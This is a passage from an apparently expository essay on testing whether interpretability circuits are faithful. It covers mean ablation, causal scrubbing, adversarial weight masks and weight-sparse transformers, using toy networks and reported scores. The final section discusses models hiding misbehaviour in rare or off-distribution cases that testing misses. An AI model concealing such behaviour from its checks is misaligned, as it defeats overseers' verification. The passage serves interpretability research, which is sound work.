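If the interventions set different tasks, researchers should also be able to predict what a circuit lacks when it fails under a new one. For the copying circuits, mean ablation should require extra edges that carry the target token's identity, and zero ablation should require those edges plus others that supply constants. Researchers could search for circuits under each replacement and check whether the added edges carry this information on ordinary inputs. If they do, and the new circuits are still much smaller than the network, the low scores came from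 a different task. If zero ablation requires keeping most of the network, or the added edges have no identifiable function, it is more likely that the replacement has broken the model.

Different choices in the experiment can change a faithfulness score for different reasons. The Tracr result is good evidence that zero ablation and resampling can define different tasks. Keeping whole components also tests a different hypothesis from keeping single edges, and Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit at the level its discoverers used to define it. But the size of the averaging set affects measurement error, and redefining the task would not make a score that depends on that size more informative.

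## How demanding a test of faithfulness should be

A circuit can pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity even if the network never uses it. Suppose an input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and four components process it. E outputs x, M and G each copy E, and R outputs E minus G. The network's answer is the sign of M + R. On ordinary inputs R is always 0, so the answer reaches the output through M. Every component's mean output is 0.

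| Test | E | M | G | R | M + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | x | x | x | 0 | x |
| Keep E and M, set the others to their means | x | x | 0 | 0 | x |
| Keep E and R, set the others to their means | x | 0 | 0 | x | x |
| Set only E and M to their means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set only E and R to their means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true circuit, E and M, passes both tests, and so does the false circuit, E and R. Setting G to its mean lets R carry x, which R never does in the intact network. The false circuit is also minimal, since neither of its components works alone. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns such criteria as preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. Mean ablation gives the same result on every input, so more data would not expose the false circuit, and a stricter test has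 to try replacements other than the mean.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that a hypothesis allows, all in the same run. The hypothesis states which components matter and what each one represents. If it is right, a component's output on one input should be interchangeable with its output on any other input that has the same represented value. Anything irrelevant should be interchangeable with its value on a random input.

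*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and a label. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks the second number, D checks whether either test succeeded, and component C and the third number are irrelevant. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output.

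1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label. On this input D should be true.
2. Draw another input on which D is true, such as (8, 0, 4). On this input A should be true and B false.
3. For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 9), and use only the 6. Fill A's other two places from a random input.
4. For B, draw an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 5), and use only the 2. Fill the other places from another random input.
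5. Compute C on a random input.
6. Compute D from these values, and compare the average loss over many draws with the intact network's loss.

In the four-component network, this procedure distinguishes the two circuits. Under the hypothesis that the answer runs from E through R, M and G are irrelevant at different steps, so the procedure gives them values from two separate random inputs, x′ and x″. The sum becomes x + x′ − x″, which has the right sign only 75% of the time. Under the true hypothesis, R takes its value from another input, where it is also 0, so the sum is always x.

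*Causal scrubbing* defends resampling by considering what researchers mean when they call a component irrelevant. If they meant that the network never reads the component's output, they could test the claim by replacing that output with enormous numbers. That would wreck most real networks, so they must mean the weaker claim that later components may rely on the output's usual range of values, but not on which input produced them. Resampling tests this weaker claim, whereas zero and mean ablation also remove the usual variation.

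The first results were mixed. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network has the same loss as the intact one, and 0% means its loss is as high as the intact network's when the correct labels are randomly shuffled. For a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%. The combined hypothesis, which made the most specific claims and mixed as many as 51 inputs in one run, scored 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simplest hypothesis scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information through several more paths.

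These percentages are hard to interpret. The intact parenthesis model had a loss of only 0.0003. If it was equally confident on every string, and half the strings were balanced, shuffling the labels would raise its loss to about 4.1. A model that ignored its input and gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, for a score of 83%. A model that was as confident as the intact one but wrong on 14% of strings would score only 72%, although its answers would be far more informative.

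In the discussion below *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors admitted to having been wrong to claim to know what the scores meant. This author had first thought they showed that the explanations were seriously incomplete, then became agnostic. In a later review, the author concluded that very faithful explanations are infeasible for anything but toy models, and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter worried that the method sets too high a bar for a legitimate circuit. But the bar can be met, since a third commenter reported that an explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic held up well.

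### Removing weights by any amount and in any combination

Causal scrubbing draws its replacements at random, so rare failures have little effect on the average. A stricter standard requires the explanation to hold under the worst replacement a search can find. Researchers developed this standard for methods that split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input. For each input, they kept only the parts with the largest estimated effect and trained them to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. But it removed all the inactive parts together, so it could produce a false decomposition.

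For example, suppose a network computes y = 2x with a single weight of 2. Someone proposes splitting that weight into a separate part for each of the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Each part has a weight of 2, and a remainder of −4 brings the total to 2. On input 1, the first part alone gives the right output, 2, so the decomposition passes a test that removes everything else at once, even though it is only a lookup table. If the second part is also unnecessary on input 1, keeping it alongside the first should not change the output, but it raises the weight to 4 and doubles the output.

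Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, close this gap by testing partial removals and arbitrary combinations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, which they call subcomponents. A second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The test then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

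m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The decomposition is faithful if the output stays close to the original for every possible choice of all the r values.

Testing combinations detects parts that cancel each other out. Both parts count as important because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not. Testing partial removal detects parts that seem to have no effect when we compare only full presence with full absence. For example, suppose a part raises A from 4 to 6 in the earlier unit that computes |A − 5|. The unit outputs 1 with or without that part, but 0 when the part is at half strength.

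Bushnaq and colleagues want the test to be this strict so that explanations of single inputs can combine into an explanation of the whole network. If one set of parts explains the first input and another explains the second, a network with both sets should still handle both inputs. The lookup table does not meet this requirement.

Nobody can test every mask, and random sampling seldom finds the worst ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, a search could still find masks that made the output worse than random. They therefore also trained with masks chosen by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

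They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of its subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The right-hand column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
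| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

About 2% of the subcomponents in use at each position therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, though with the loss of a much less trained model. The decomposition clearly fails the full standard, though how badly it does under the adversarial search depends on how long the search runs. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Spreading probability evenly over the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches made the model confidently wrong.

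### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

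They extracted circuits for 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuits' units, called nodes, are single neurons and single entries of other vectors. For each task, they used an optimiser to choose which nodes to keep, minimising both the task loss and the number of nodes. They set each deleted node to its mean over the training data. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

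The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

To validate their circuits, Gao and colleagues showed that the circuits could do the tasks with every other node fixed at its mean activation, and that the models did badly when only the circuit's nodes were fixed at their means. Because the means are taken over all the training data, this method also removes information that paired prompts share, such as the variable name in one task. Patching between the two prompts would leave that information in place.

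They concede that the circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early tests, replacing the irrelevant nodes' values with values from random training inputs hurt the circuits' performance much more than mean ablation did. Nodes with supposedly equivalent values were interchangeable only on some tasks.

### Whether off-distribution tests are conservative

Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend mean ablation. They argue that off-distribution states should make a circuit look worse than it is, so a circuit that passes the test deserves some trust.

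1. With every node outside the circuit at its mean, the model still does the task.
2. If the circuit does not depend on those nodes, their unusual values make no difference.
3. If the circuit does depend on them, unusual values will harm performance much more often than they help.
4. A circuit that passes is therefore unlikely to owe its success to unusual values.
5. So passing is evidence that the circuit does the task in the intact model.

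The experiments support step 1, although Gao and colleagues rescale and shift each pruned model's final scores to correct its confidence. Step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 is plausible for an arbitrary edit, because training has tuned the network to its usual activations. A stronger reason to trust a pass is that the deleted nodes have constant values, so they carry no information about which of the two answers is right. A circuit that reliably picks the right answer must therefore carry that information itself.

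But a circuit may compute the answer without being the part that computes it in the intact network. E and R compute x perfectly once G is set to its mean. The necessity test, which Gao and colleagues use as a safeguard, doesn't help here because the false circuit shares E with the true one.

Some edits also systematically improve performance. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of components that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply, as negative name movers may do. On prompts where the heuristic works, these components only hurt performance, so removing them makes an incomplete circuit look better. Resampling can cause a similar error. If the same noise n reaches the output through two paths, it adds up to 2n, which has four times the variance of n. Resampling the two copies from separate inputs gives only twice the variance, so the scrubbed network may outperform the real one.

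Step 4 is the weakest because it assumes that researchers pick the circuit independently of the test. Gao and colleagues' optimiser chooses nodes by the loss under mean ablation, and they test the finished circuit the same way. Even if only one false circuit in 1,000 benefits from unusual values, a search through 1,000 independent false circuits would have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. If R multiplied its output by 3, keeping E and R would give 3x, a more confident right answer than the true circuit's x. An optimiser that minimised loss would then choose the false circuit. The subspace illusion is a real case in which a search found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

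Passing the test is therefore strong evidence that a circuit can do the task, but weaker evidence that the network does the task that way. Sparse weights make the second claim easier to check. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. A researcher could check whether any of the other 32 connect to a component that does what G does.

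Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from a prediction about the unpruned model. In another circuit, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains unmatched open brackets.

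Both predictions came true. The error on long lists appeared in the unpruned model, where no edited activation can explain it. It also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so the error alone doesn't identify these particular nodes. But the errors closely follow the strength of the signal that carries the average, which links them more specifically to the circuit.

### True accounts that a strict test rejects

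A worst-case test can err the other way and reject a correct description of normal operation. In the four-component network, E and M produce the answer on every ordinary input. If a mask removes G and keeps R, the sum doubles to 2x. The sign is still right, but the output has changed, so the strict standard requires the explanation to include G, even though on ordinary inputs G only keeps R at 0.

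Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more realistic case. Networks may fit more circuits into a layer than it has neurons, and each idle circuit then adds a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, and half add 0.01 while the other half add −0.01, so the noise cancels. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of 50. The test would then reject a description that omits the idle circuits, even though the network computes nothing with them.

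Bushnaq and colleagues make such fine-tuning harder by requiring the adversary to use the same masks on every sequence in a batch. The noise differs between inputs, so the adversary has to exploit flaws that affect many inputs. Even with this restriction, the divergence reached 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think that some of this failure is a real weakness and that better methods could produce much more robust decompositions, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

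Causal scrubbing can also reject a correct hypothesis, because a run that mixes 51 inputs may create unusual combinations of values. The drop from 84% or 88% to 72% could come partly from this and partly from errors in the more specific hypothesis. When a reader of *Causal scrubbing* suggested adding edits that ought to change the model's behaviour, one author likewise worried that such edits might take the model so far off distribution that a correct hypothesis would fail.

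### Matching the test to the use

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the standard on the edits someone might really make and the inputs on which the edited model has to work. The same four-component network then needs different explanations for different purposes.

E and M are enough to describe normal operation. The most relevant tests use new inputs, or replacements that stay close to natural states. A failure under an extreme mask counts against the description only if an ordinary input can produce a similar state. This standard is weaker than worst-case ablation but stricter than a single mean ablation, because the description must also exclude E and R.

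To predict the effect of an edit, a researcher needs to include G and R in the explanation if anyone might remove G. The test should cover the planned edits and likely combinations of them. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects. This removal is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would probably be limited to a few inputs. A search for systematic failures is therefore more useful here than a guarantee that holds for every mask.

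Ruling out hidden behaviour requires a more demanding test, because even a single rare failure may matter. *Causal scrubbing* mentions the need to judge arguments that a model will misbehave in cases that random testing misses, either because they are very rare or because they lie outside the training data. An explanation used for this purpose should account for dangerous states that never occurred in the test data, so it should include any component that was inactive on those inputs but that some other input could activate.

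Even the worst-case test covers only part of this risk. The same decomposition that changes modestly under a 20-step search breaks down completely under a 320-step search, so a search that finds no failure gives little assurance unless it was thorough. The masks also only weaken parts of the network while it processes ordinary text. They can release a behaviour that another part was suppressing, but they may never activate one that depends on an unusual prompt. To rule out such a behaviour, a researcher would have to search over inputs as well as masks.
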